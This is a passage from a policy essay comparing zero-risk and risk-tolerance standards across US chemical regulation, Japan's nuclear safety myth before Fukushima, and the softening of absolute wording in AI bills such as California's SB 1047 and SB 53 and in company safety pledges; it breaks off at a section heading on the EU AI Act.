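Part of the argument is that very strict limits take more time and staff, because each needs more evidence to survive a lawsuit. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace limits, typically sought the strictest standard that would hold up in court. By 1981 it had regulated 23 health hazards, 14 of them in a single proceeding. The government's research institute had recommended more than 30 other limits that OSHA had not addressed. Industry sued over every major OSHA rule except one. That rule, for the chemical acrylonitrile, did not push companies to the limit of what was technically possible.

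Strict rules also use up political support. Mendeloff suggests that many people would accept making an industry spend $1 billion a year to prevent 100 fatal cancers, but would object to spending $100 billion to prevent 10,000, even though the cost is $10 million per cancer in both cases.

Mendeloff then compares an agency that issues one rule a year cutting exposure by 95 percent with one that issues five rules a year, each cutting exposure by 50 percent. Suppose five chemicals each kill 100 workers a year, and deaths fall in proportion to exposure. The strict rule saves 95 lives a year, and the five moderate rules save 250.

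The moderate rules would probably also cost less per life saved, because the last reductions tend to be the most expensive. OSHA cut the acrylonitrile limit from 20 parts per million to 2, at an average cost of $3.5 million per death averted. Mendeloff thinks the final step, from 3 parts per million to 2, probably cost at least twice as much per death averted.

This result depends on how many moderate rules an agency can issue in place of a strict one. A 95 percent cut saves 1.9 times as many lives as a 50 percent cut, so the agency saves more lives only if it issues at least two moderate rules for each strict rule it gives up. If it relaxes its standards and still issues only one rule a year, more workers die.

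The assumption of equal hazards matters too. Let H be the number of deaths from the worst chemical and h the number from each of the other four. The single strict rule saves more lives if:

0.95H > 0.5H + (4 × 0.5h)

This simplifies to H > 4.4h, so one strict rule is better if the worst chemical kills more than about 4.4 times as many people as each of the others. Real hazards may well be that unequal. Mendeloff reports that asbestos accounted for almost 90 percent of the fatal cancers that five OSHA standards were expected to prevent.

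Finally, the strict agency can catch up if no new hazards appear. With only five chemicals to regulate, it finishes after five years, assuming that each rule starts saving lives in the year it is issued:

| Year | Total lives saved by one strict rule a year | Total lives saved by five moderate rules in year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 250 |
| 2 | 285 | 500 |
| 3 | 570 | 750 |
| 4 | 950 | 1,000 |
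| 5 | 1,425 | 1,250 |

From then on the strict rules save 475 lives a year and the moderate ones save 250, unless the second agency tightens its limits. Mendeloff acknowledges that strictness might protect people better in the long run, but only if new hazards eventually stop emerging and saving a life later counts about the same as saving one now. In 1981 regulators had yet to address hundreds of animal carcinogens, which favors moderate rules. Moderate rules might also be better for AI if developers keep releasing new kinds of systems faster than a regulator can assess them.

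Mendeloff considers the conceptual argument strong but concedes that the empirical case is "much weaker." Nobody had compared the costs and benefits of regulating the chemicals that agencies had left alone, so few of them may have been worth regulating.

### Other explanations for the delay

Industry lawsuits slowed OSHA down, but environmental groups used lawsuits to speed up the EPA, which weakens litigation as an alternative explanation for the small number of rules. The EPA issued its final limits for asbestos, beryllium and mercury only after the Environmental Defense Fund won a court order, and in the 1980s courts ordered it to propose limits for arsenic and radioactive pollutants. The threat of such orders may also have made the EPA more reluctant to list pollutants.

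Money doesn't seem to explain the slow listing process. A health assessment cost between $68,000 and $320,000, so assessing all 37 priority pollutants would have cost less than $12 million. A shortage of scientists could still have delayed the work. Mendeloff thought doubling or tripling rule-writing budgets would add more rules than speeding up each rule would, which suggests strictness was only part of the problem.

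Hostile officials explain some of the delay. While Anne Gorsuch ran the EPA under President Reagan, from 1981 to 1983, the agency listed no pollutants and neither proposed nor finalized any limits under section 112. But the Carter administration, which environmental groups expected more from, finalized no limits either. It listed three pollutants, proposed limits for one, and missed a one-year deadline that Congress had set in 1977 for deciding whether to list cadmium and a group of combustion products.

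Graham points out that section 112 worked badly under all five of the EPA's administrators, who differed in party and in how much they cared about the environment. This is a good reason to blame the law as well as the people running it, although the EPA funded Graham's research. But the law's wording was much the same in the early 1970s, when the EPA regulated pollutants faster, so it can't explain the whole slowdown.

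The effect of scientific uncertainty is harder to separate from that of strictness. In *EPA's Progress in Regulating Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1983), the congressional watchdog GAO blamed changes in policy and uncertainty about how much data the EPA needed. Section 112 didn't specify what evidence would justify listing a pollutant. Without such a standard, an agency will probably want more evidence when a listing could close an industry than when it would lead to a cheap filter.

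The best evidence that strictness was not the only cause is that the EPA was also slow in the same period under a more flexible law, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which let it weigh costs against risks. Five years after the law passed, the EPA had used it to regulate only asbestos, PCBs and chlorofluorocarbons, out of the 55,000 existing chemicals it covered. A government committee had recommended 42 priority items for testing, and the EPA had addressed three. Some of this delay was because the law was new.

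Strictness probably delayed some rules, most clearly the one for vinyl chloride. The evidence doesn't show how many more rules the EPA would have issued under a less strict law. Environmental groups apparently thought the additional rules would be worth a compromise. According to the 1986 article *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation*, they had offered to accept standards based on the best available technology, instead of zero risk, if the EPA listed many more pollutants. Neither the agency nor Congress gave them that deal.

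### Dwyer and Giovinazzo on symbolic laws

The legal scholar John Dwyer argued in 1990 that section 112 was "more symbolic than functional." As *What Comes after Technology* (Mank 1994) summarizes his argument, legislators got credit for voting for an ample margin of safety and left the EPA and the courts to balance health against jobs. The law ignored the administrative and political pressures that would stop the EPA from carrying it out. On this account, legislators had little reason to fix the wording because they had already received the political benefit.

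In *Defending Overstatement*, Giovinazzo agrees that parts of the Clean Air Act demand the impossible, but argues that Congress did this deliberately and that it worked. An agency allowed to consider cost can always cite it as a reason to wait. If the law forbids that excuse, citizens can sue the agency for failing to act. Officials can still be practical when they work out the details.

Both scholars call a mandate symbolic when it is too strict to carry out literally. They disagree about whether such mandates tend to become rules that do little to change conduct.

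Giovinazzo's main example is section 109, which requires the EPA to set national air quality standards for widespread pollutants such as ozone and fine particles. The standards must protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety," and the EPA may not consider cost. By 1977 Congress knew these pollutants probably had no safe level. A House committee admitted that the assumption of a safe threshold "appears to be false," but Congress kept the requirement.

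In 1997 the EPA tightened the standards for ozone and particles but left both well above zero. Industry groups asked the Supreme Court to let the agency weigh costs, but in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) the Court unanimously refused, and the tighter standards survived. The EPA's own studies indicated that some people would still be harmed at the permitted levels, so Giovinazzo concludes that the agency must have considered cost without admitting it. The public got cleaner air, but the EPA could not openly explain why it had not set the limits lower.

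Comparing sections 109 and 112 is the best way to test the two accounts, because both are part of the Clean Air Act and the EPA applied both. Under section 109, the EPA had to review each standard every five years, and states could consider cost when deciding how to meet it. Under section 112, the EPA could usually delay listing a pollutant indefinitely, but once it listed one, plants could face severe limits within about a year.

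Giovinazzo's argument is therefore strongest where an agency must start regulating but has some flexibility about how to finish. Section 112 instead gave the EPA discretion about starting and little flexibility about finishing. Citizens could force the agency to act on pollutants it had already listed, as Giovinazzo would expect, but they had much less power to make it act on the dozens it hadn't listed, which fits Dwyer's account.

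The comparison isn't perfect, because the pollutants also differed. Goldstein and Carruth note that scientists had direct evidence that pollutants such as ozone caused harm at the levels people breathed outdoors. For benzene, they had evidence only from workplaces, where concentrations were about a thousand times higher than the worst expected outdoors. The EPA would have found strict rules easier to defend for ozone than for benzene, however the law was worded.

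Giovinazzo also relied on the courts' general practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, which gave the EPA some of its flexibility. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so an AI regulator with an impossible mandate would now have less freedom to interpret it pragmatically, unless Congress clearly gave the regulator that discretion.

### How the courts separated "safe" from "risk-free"

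In 1980, the Supreme Court struck down an OSHA rule that would have cut the workplace limit for benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. The lead opinion said that a workplace can be "safe" without being risk-free, and that OSHA must find a significant risk that a rule could reduce before issuing one.

The opinion gave two examples to show what "significant" meant. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't count, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling gasoline vapor might. The second risk is a million times the first, so OSHA still had wide room to choose a threshold, but it now had to show that the existing risk was significant.

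In 1987 the D.C. Circuit applied similar reasoning to section 112. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued over the EPA's withdrawal of the tighter vinyl chloride proposal, arguing that the EPA had to require zero emissions if it couldn't identify a safe level. The court disagreed, noting that Congress had dropped language from an earlier Senate bill that would have prohibited emissions unless the evidence showed they were harmless. The judges also found it hard to believe that Congress had meant to shut down entire industries without any member discussing it.

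The court also rejected the EPA's approach. The agency's lawyer had said that the EPA could set a limit of 99 parts per million for a pollutant known to cause harm at 100, if nothing lower was feasible. The judges objected that this based the limit on feasibility instead of health. They required the EPA to first decide what level of risk was acceptable, considering only health. It could then consider cost and technology when deciding how much stricter to make the limit to provide an ample margin of safety.

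A risk-tolerance standard can set a firm upper limit on risk and allow some flexibility below it. Suppose the EPA decides that a lifetime cancer risk of one in 10,000 is acceptable, and a factory exposes its neighbors to a risk of one in 1,000. The factory has to reduce the risk tenfold even if it can't afford to. The EPA may then consider cost when deciding whether to require a further cut to one in 100,000.

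Trimble (1988) argues that the court in *NRDC v. EPA* gave the EPA too much freedom, because Congress designed the Act to make companies develop technology that seemed infeasible and explicitly mentioned cost in the sections where it wanted the EPA to consider it. The objection is serious, since the Supreme Court used a similar argument about section 109 in 2001, but it supports ignoring cost more than it supports a limit of zero.

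Benzene was the first carcinogen that the EPA regulated under the new approach (Travis 1988). In 1989, nineteen years after Congress passed section 112, the agency put a number on "safe" by deciding that a lifetime cancer risk of about one in 10,000 for the most exposed person would generally be acceptable.

### Technology first, then remaining risk

Congress rewrote section 112 in 1990 and listed 189 pollutants itself, so the EPA could no longer avoid regulating them by failing to list them. GAO official J. Dexter Peach told Congress that the EPA now had ten years to regulate more than 20 times as many toxic pollutants as before.

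The first stage used technology standards. Existing plants in each industry had to do at least as well as the average of the cleanest 12 percent, and new plants had to match the best similar plant. In the second stage, the EPA had to examine the remaining risk and issue stricter rules if necessary. A lifetime cancer risk above one in a million for the most exposed person would trigger this action.

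The EPA sped up. GAO's *Clean Air Rulemaking* counts more than 150 proposed and final air rules and guidance documents by the fall of 1993, the fastest pace in the agency's history. But *Air Pollution*, a GAO report from 2000, found that the agency had missed 198 of 247 deadlines, or 80 percent. Both figures cover all of the 1990 amendments, including parts unrelated to toxic pollutants.

Goldstein and Carruth doubt that the new approach was faster or cheaper overall, and they found little evidence on whether it made people healthier. The technology standards removed many tons of pollution, but for most of the 189 chemicals nobody knew whether outdoor levels had been harming anyone. The law treated benzene, which causes leukemia, the same as toluene, a related chemical that does not cause leukemia and has no known toxic effect on people at levels near those found outdoors. The EPA did not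 issue the first of the rules on residual risk until 2005.

Goldstein and Carruth also criticize the focus on the most exposed person. They compare two plants:

| | Plant near New York City | Plant in the Mojave Desert |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 10 million | 4 |
| Highest individual lifetime risk | 5 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Average lifetime risk | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
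| Expected cancers | 1 every 70 years | 1 every 17.5 million years |

A rule based on the most exposed person would regulate the desert plant but not the New York plant. An AI regulator would similarly have to choose between limiting the risk to any one user and limiting the number of people a product is likely to harm.

Goldstein and Carruth argue that the EPA had already regulated nearly all the toxic pollutants known to pose a risk outdoors before 1990, and could have regulated newly discovered ones under the old law. This seems optimistic, because the EPA listed benzene in 1977 and didn't issue its first final limits on benzene until 1984.

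The 1990 law covered more pollutants and plants than the old one, but it is much harder to say whether it saved more lives per dollar. The softer standard doesn't fully explain the increase in rules, because Congress also removed the EPA's discretion over listing and set new deadlines. The law became stricter in one respect, since anyone who wanted a chemical removed from the list now had to show that it wasn't harmful. As with old pesticides after 1996, requiring the EPA to work through a list may have mattered more than the exact standard.

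### A goal of zero beside an enforceable limit

US drinking-water law keeps zero as a goal without making it a legal limit. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, the EPA first sets a nonenforceable health goal for a contaminant, at a level that causes no known or expected harm and includes a margin of safety. It then sets an enforceable limit as close to that goal as is feasible, taking cost and technology into account.

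In 1985 the EPA set goals of zero in drinking water for five industrial chemicals that it considered known or probable carcinogens. Chemical companies sued, arguing that the 1980 benzene decision required the agency to find a significant risk first. The D.C. Circuit upheld the goals in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), issued three days after the vinyl chloride ruling. The workplace law at issue in the benzene decision called for "safe" conditions, but the water law covered any contaminant that might have "any adverse effect" on health. Congress had also ordered the EPA in 1986 to regulate these five chemicals.

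The companies had a reason to fight the goal even though nobody could enforce it against them. A goal of zero requires the enforceable limit to be as low as is feasible, whereas a goal of 5 parts per billion allows the limit to stay at 5 even when water companies could easily do better.

The EPA has used the same design for PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. In April 2024 it set goals of zero for two of them, PFOA and PFOS, and enforceable limits of 4 parts per trillion, about the lowest level that laboratories can reliably measure. In May 2025 it said it would keep those limits but planned to extend water systems' compliance deadline from 2029 to 2031. It also planned to rescind the limits covering four other PFAS. The goal of zero for PFOA and PFOS didn't prevent the proposed delay, because the law allows the EPA to consider what water systems can manage.

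## How promises of absolute safety weakened nuclear regulation in Japan

In the American cases, legislators or campaigners pressed regulators to eliminate a risk, whereas power companies and officials in Japan told the public that nuclear plants were already completely safe. They said this to win consent for the plants, but the promise then made it awkward to prepare for an accident.

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The plant lost almost all its electricity, its cooling systems failed, and fuel melted in three reactors. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international nuclear safety standards, concluded in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) that one major factor was a widespread assumption in Japan that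 such an accident was "simply unthinkable."

### How a promise of safety can delay safeguards

*The myth of absolute safety* (Benedict, 2014) traces the promise to the 1950s. Many Japanese people associated nuclear power with Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and in 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation poisoning. More than 30 million people signed a petition against nuclear weapons. Business leaders and officials who wanted nuclear power responded with media campaigns about its benefits and safety.

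Public opposition continued, and it may have pushed the companies into stronger safety claims. Yoichi Funabashi chaired the foundation behind an independent investigation of the accident. *Japan's mistakes* (Powell, 2012) reports that he said anti-nuclear feeling forced companies to present their plants as completely safe.

The promise could then hold back safety improvements in four steps:

1. A company and its regulator declare a plant completely safe.
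2. Someone proposes a new safeguard or an evacuation drill, which implies that the plant could have an accident.
3. Managers and officials fear that residents will ask why the plant needs it, or demand a shutdown until it is ready, so they put it off.
4. Years pass without a disaster, and the people who made the claim come to believe it.

When a company has promised zero risk of a meltdown, announcing a new cooling pump suggests that the promise was false. A company that had admitted to a risk of one in 10,000 a year could present the same pump as progress.

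The independent investigators called this the "absolute safety myth." They thought officials and companies had sacrificed the public's "great safety" in pursuit of its "small peace of mind."

### What the investigations found

Some of the clearest evidence concerns preparations for accidents. Funabashi said that power companies never bought radiation-resistant robots designed for nuclear disasters, because buying them would suggest that the plants were not 100 percent safe. The IAEA found that, for the same reason, officials had in some cases not updated regulations or held complex emergency drills.

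Officials also passed up a chance to plan for an accident like Fukushima. After an earthquake hit another TEPCO plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in 2007, government agencies discussed preparing for a nuclear accident caused by a natural disaster. Juraku and Sugawara (2021) report in *Structural Ignorance of Expertise in Nuclear Safety Controversies* that the agencies left the emergency system unchanged on the grounds that changing it "might fuel unrest and misunderstanding of local residents." When the tsunami struck four years later, Japan had separate arrangements for nuclear emergencies and natural disasters, but no coordinated plan for both at once.

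TEPCO had some warning about the tsunami too. Japanese scientists had not considered a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible, but before the accident TEPCO ran a trial calculation using a newer model from a government research body. The calculated flood levels were similar to those of March 2011. TEPCO had added no protection in response and was still studying the question when the tsunami struck.

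According to Benedict, TEPCO discussed building a higher sea wall in 2008, after its simulations suggested waves of up to 52 feet. The wall would have cost several billion yen, which TEPCO could afford. But a manager warned that if the company spoiled the scenery for the sake of safety, residents might start questioning the plant's safety. The wall would have taken about four years to build, so it probably would not have been ready for the 2011 tsunami, but the decision not to build it is still evidence of how managers thought.

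In October 2012 TEPCO admitted to a "latent fear that plant shutdown would be required" until new measures for severe accidents were in place, according to the company reform document quoted in *Fukushima operator admits downplaying tsunami risk*. TEPCO had also worried that such measures would alarm people living nearby and "add momentum to anti-nuclear movements." It had taken some such measures in 2002 and none since.

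The admission is strong evidence for the third step because it embarrassed the company that made it, but it fits the fourth step less well. A manager who fears that a safeguard will expose a weakness must suspect that the weakness exists, whereas the IAEA describes an assumption so deep that people rarely noticed they were making it. Both could be true of different people, or of the same organization at different times. The distinction matters because better information might correct a sincere belief, but it would do little to change the behavior of a manager who already knows about the problem and is hiding it.

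### The draft safety goals of 2003

Japan came close to replacing the promise of absolute safety with a stated tolerance for risk. After a fatal accident at a nuclear fuel factory in 1999, the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government advisory body, set up a committee to draft safety goals. Its members included social scientists and representatives of labor unions and consumer groups. In 2003 the committee proposed qualitative and numerical goals much like those the United States had adopted in 1986, and in 2006 it added technical targets for reactors.

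The Nuclear Safety Commission received the proposals but never endorsed them. Juraku and Sugawara cite earlier research by Sugawara and Inamura, which found that nuclear experts and practitioners feared the public's reaction if they acknowledged any "mortality risk." A numerical goal would have required officials to call some chance of killing people acceptable, which was hard to do after promising complete safety.

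Supporters of nuclear power used the draft goals anyway, as evidence that the plants were already safe enough. One expert pointed out that the calculated risks of reactor damage were 100 to 1,000 times lower than the proposed targets. The expert acknowledged that the calculations left out external events such as tsunamis but assumed, without clear evidence, that the margin was large enough to cover them.

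That assumption could fail badly. Suppose the target is one meltdown per 10,000 years of operation, and the calculated risk is 1,000 times lower, at one per 10 million years. If a tsunami big enough to cause a meltdown hits the site once every 2,000 years on average, the true risk is about one meltdown per 2,000 years, which is five times the target and 5,000 times the calculated risk.

Specialists knew about this gap. In the 1990s, some regulatory experts planned to make companies include external events in their next round of risk assessments, ten years later. Apart from some work on earthquakes after 2006, this mostly didn't happen. Juraku and Sugawara think the industry had a reason not to do fuller assessments, which might have shown that plants missed the proposed goals.

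A risk-tolerance standard can therefore also serve as reassurance if nobody enforces it or checks what the estimates leave out. It can be based on the wrong harm, too. Shunsuke Kondo, who led the effort to introduce safety goals in Japan, later regretted basing the targets on people's exposure to radiation rather than on land contamination. A plant could meet an exposure target and still have an accident that emptied whole towns, as long as residents left in time.

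### The rival explanation of regulatory capture

The parliamentary investigation blamed regulatory capture, meaning the industry had gained control of its regulator. It found that the power companies' federation had lobbied to weaken a revision of the earthquake guidelines, and that regulators and companies had held improper discussions about rules for severe accidents. Funabashi similarly said that "the regulators pretended to regulate and the utilities pretended to be regulated." The main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

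Regulatory capture could explain much of the delay even without a myth of absolute safety. A captured regulator would not insist on new safeguards, which cost companies money, or on shutdowns, which cost them more. In 1992, for example, the ministry asked companies to prepare for accidents more severe than their plants were designed to withstand, but it made this voluntary, and the companies did little.

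But regulatory capture explains less well why the regulator avoided the safety goals. The industry had begun studying such goals itself in the late 1980s and calculated that its reactors would easily meet them, so a regulator that cared only about the industry's costs had little reason to avoid them. Cost also seems an unlikely reason to refuse a few robots.

The promise of absolute safety doesn't seem to have weakened protection against earthquakes. The IAEA found that Japanese plants had ample safety margins against them, and it saw no sign that the shaking in 2011 had damaged Fukushima Daiichi's main safety features. Perhaps companies that promised zero risk could cite earthquake-proof foundations as a reason an accident was impossible, whereas an evacuation drill makes sense only if an accident is possible. If so, the promise would have done the most damage to plans for handling an accident.

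The promise of safety and regulatory capture also reinforce each other. Suzuki's *Creating the "shape of this country"* quotes the parliamentary investigators' finding that regulators and companies had both insisted safety was "guaranteed," and so shared an interest in avoiding shutdowns and lawsuits. A new safety rule embarrasses a regulator that has vouched for a plant almost as much as it embarrasses the company, so the company has less need to lobby. Capture in turn protects the promise, because the officials in the best position to challenge it fail to do so.

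The independent investigators included both elements in their definition of the myth, describing a taboo on discussing nuclear disasters that rested on the interests of the "nuclear village," the network of people and organizations promoting nuclear power. It is hard to say which element mattered more, because the accident discredited the promise and Japan replaced the regulator soon afterward.

### What Japan changed

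In September 2012 Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority and placed it under the environment ministry, away from the officials who promoted nuclear power. New rules that took effect in 2013 required companies to reassess the danger from earthquakes, tsunamis and other external events. Companies also had to prepare for damage to the reactor core, a step that had previously been voluntary. They had to review each plant's safety regularly and submit the results.

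Japan also required existing plants to meet new standards, which is known as backfitting. This could weaken the third step of the mechanism. If every plant has to meet the latest standards, an upgrade no longer suggests that its owner lied about safety. But backfitting also means a new standard can force a working reactor to shut down, so officials may hesitate to issue one, much as the EPA hesitated to list air pollutants when listing one could close an industry.

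The new authority began studying safety goals as soon as it was set up. In April 2013, after half a year of study, it accepted the 2003 draft as a basis for discussion. It also added a limit on how often a plant may have an accident that releases more than 100 terabecquerels of cesium-137, a radioactive substance that contaminates land for decades. This limit partly corrected the omission that Kondo regretted.

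Juraku and Sugawara criticize the authority for not explaining the basis for its decision or opening its deliberations to the public. One of its officials said the goals had "nothing to do with social acceptance." But science can't determine how often an accident is tolerable. That requires a value judgment, which the old regulator had avoided by not adopting a number. The new authority adopted one but denied that doing so involved a value judgment.

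Juraku and Sugawara also see a continuing demand that regulators' tools give certain results. Before 2011, many people in the industry dismissed probabilistic risk assessment because its results were uncertain, and the new authority has cited its "incompleteness" as a reason to rely on it less. In 2016 the authority banned using computer forecasts of radioactive fallout to make emergency decisions. Emergency plans depended heavily on those forecasts before the accident, even though nobody can reliably predict when a damaged reactor will leak. Juraku and Sugawara would have let officials keep using the software to compare scenarios and design drills.

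### The warning of a new safety myth

The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022) reviewed what Japan had learned in the ten years after the disaster. In its conclusion, Suzuki warns that the strict new rules are creating a new safety myth, in which the regulator sets "homework," companies complete it, and everyone treats a passing grade as proof of safety. Executives told interviewers that once a plant meets the requirements, neither the companies nor the regulator sees much need to improve it.

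Suzuki worries most that this system works only if the regulator thinks of every danger. Local governments near nuclear plants, for instance, must submit evacuation plans, but a plan can meet the requirements and still fail in a situation it doesn't cover. Suzuki would prefer regulators to set an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and let each company work out how to meet it.

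The new myth, if it exists, is milder than the old one. Suzuki acknowledges that the 2013 rules treat accidents as possible, which the old promise did not. Some of the review's witnesses, including a TEPCO executive, had an interest in looser rules. Suzuki's alternative also requires regulators to talk frankly with companies that had recently hidden their own doubts about safety.

Shunichi Tanaka, the authority's first chairman, wanted all such discussions held in public so that nobody would suspect a private deal. Suzuki replies that a company can hardly ask for a more efficient rule in front of an audience that doesn't trust it. Both have a point, and a regulator could perhaps satisfy both if it let companies propose alternatives in writing and then published its reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

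### Asking for failure plans after promising safety

The problem the Fukushima investigators described in nuclear regulation could arise for any regulator, including one overseeing AI, that promises there will be no failures and later has to ask for plans to deal with one. Suppose a government approves an AI model for use in hospitals and announces that experts have proved it carries no risk. A year later, the regulator wants the developer to rehearse shutting down every copy at once and hospitals to practice working without it. Journalists ask what has changed. The official who signed the approval now has a reason to drop the rehearsal, and the developer has a reason not to report a near miss.

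Regulators can most easily ask for such plans before approval, when the plans don't contradict anything the government has said. A regulator could refuse to consider any application that lacks a tested shutdown procedure, and publish its estimate of the residual risk with its decision. Later safeguards would then look like attempts to lower a known risk.

Japan's experience is a weaker argument against zero-risk standards themselves. An agency that refuses every permit because nobody can prove zero risk makes no false promise, and the FDA made none when it banned food dyes under the Delaney clause. The danger comes when a government demands zero risk but also badly wants the technology, because officials then face pressure to certify something they can't know. AI developers speak more openly about catastrophic risks than Japan's power companies did, but they might become less open if a law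 allowed them to sell only models they had declared free of risk.

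## What happened to absolute wording in AI bills, laws and company pledges

No major AI law requires a developer to declare its models free of risk. But some bills, draft rules and company pledges began with absolute or near-absolute wording that was later softened. New York's RAISE Act, in the last row of the table, is a useful comparison because it allowed some risk from the start.

| Text | First wording | Last wording | What happened |
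|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | Take "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk | Governor vetoed it in 2024 |
| EU AI Act, training data | "Free of errors and complete" | The same, but "to the best extent possible" | Became law, but the duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest |
| China's generative AI rules | Guarantee accurate training data | Take effective measures to make it more accurate | In force since August 2023 |
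| Anthropic's safety framework | Pause if safeguards fall behind | No promise to pause alone | Company replaced it in February 2026 |
| OpenAI's safety framework | No release above a set risk level | Requirements may change if a rival releases a riskier system | Company added the exception in April 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No release at "unreasonable risk" | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Takes effect in January 2027 |

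### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in 2024 to prevent AI catastrophes, such as a chemical attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. The bill targeted models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly ten times as many as any existing model had used.

Under the version that the state Senate considered in April, each developer would have had to determine, before training a model, whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. This standard allowed almost no hazardous capability. A model that could make it much easier to produce a nerve agent would fail the test even if hardly anyone was likely to use it that way.

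Industry groups called the test impossible, according to *SB 1047* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill. A developer has to train a model to find out what it can do, so the groups argued that developers could never make the finding in advance and could never start training.

The committee replied that a developer didn't have to make the finding. A developer that couldn't rule out a hazardous capability had to add safeguards, including strong security, a way to shut the model down and a written testing plan. It could then train and release the model unless an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe remained. The committee expected most developers to take this route. A developer therefore had to meet the near-absolute test only if it wanted to skip the safeguards.

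A later version of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), renamed the finding a "limited duty exemption" but kept the test. By June, the exemption required only "reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability, and the bill specified that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty."

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then removed the exemption. It argued in its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), that a bill based on the danger of very large models shouldn't fully exempt some of them. Every covered developer would now need a safety plan that gave reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk. The committee also made the bill stricter in one respect, by banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Earlier drafts required developers to "refrain from" releasing such models,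 which arguably meant only that they had to try.

In August, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care." Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that developers can't foresee every harm and that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law.

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" shifted attention from the evidence about a model to the developer's conduct. Suppose a developer tests a model, finds nothing alarming and releases it, and a terrorist then uses it to make a weapon. Under the first standard, a court would probably ask whether the test results justified confidence in the model, while under the second it would ask whether the developer had taken sensible precautions.

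The final bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), listed several things for courts to consider, including how a developer's safety plan compared in quality with those of companies with similarly powerful models. That comparison wouldn't settle a case by itself, but careless testing would look more reasonable if the whole industry tested carelessly.

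The final bill still banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and required yearly audits from 2026. It also required developers to assess the risk that their safety plans would be insufficient, which is close to the opposite of demanding a guarantee of safety.

### The guarantee that critics described

Opponents of California's AI safety bill nevertheless said that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of their models would cause a catastrophe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) traces this claim through the debate. Caltech researchers called such confidence "virtually impossible," although the bill already stated that it didn't require certainty. Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li objected that programmers would have to "predict every possible use of their model."

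The bill didn't require such a guarantee, though the Caltech researchers were right that no developer could give one. Supporters of nuclear power in Japan had promised absolute safety themselves, whereas in California the bill's opponents claimed that its supporters were demanding it. This claim helped the opponents because an impossible requirement is easier to argue against than a vague one.

The critics' mistake was somewhat understandable, because "reasonably exclude the possibility" sounds close to a demand for proof, especially to a reader who doesn't check what happens when a developer can't meet that standard. Even the Assembly committee, whose analysis favored the bill, wrote that a developer would be responsible for "guaranteeing the safety" of a model that other people had modified.

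The committee doubted that the June draft's rule on retrained models was feasible. The rule kept the original developer responsible until someone else retrained its model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the amount that made a new model subject to the bill. OpenAI had reported that its models' behavior began to change after 50 to 100 extra training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (word fragments). According to leaked figures, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, which is 65 million times as many. Someone else could therefore change a model's behavior with a tiny fraction of the retraining needed to transfer responsibility.

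This mattered most for companies that let anyone download and modify their models. The August amendments helped somewhat by making developers responsible only for harms their own models had caused or "materially enabled."

Brookings concludes that the false claims probably helped remove "reasonable assurance" from the bill, and that the likely result was less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty. The claims' influence is hard to gauge because Wiener also had an ordinary legal reason to prefer a standard that courts had applied for centuries. Brookings considers a different August amendment, which Anthropic had requested, more important. It let the attorney general sue only after harm had occurred or become imminent.

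### The veto and the law that replaced the bill

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill despite these concessions. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered models according to their size and cost. He argued that a small, specialized model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" while holding large models to strict standards even for basic tasks. The message doesn't mention guarantees or proof.

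Newsom's stated reasons for the veto may not have been his real ones, and he also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But if the supposed demand for a guarantee had been the main obstacle, the August amendments should have removed it. Wiener complained in a California State Senate press release that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers.

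In 2025 Wiener returned with SB 53, which Newsom signed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" in *SB 53* (2025). Large developers must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. The law does not ban releasing a dangerous model or set a particular standard for what the frameworks must achieve. During drafting, legislators dropped a plan for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

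SB 53's operative text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires a large developer to "comply with" the framework it publishes. In terms of the permit rule, the company chooses the risk threshold t, and the state can fine it for exceeding t.

SB 53 may therefore discourage firm pledges. A company that promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below one in a million could break the law by missing that target, but would find the law hard to break if it promised only to "consider" the risk. The effect is probably small, because the law applies these duties to companies with revenue above $500 million a year, and the maximum fine is less than 0.2 percent of each company's annual revenue.

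### Error-free data in the EU AI Act

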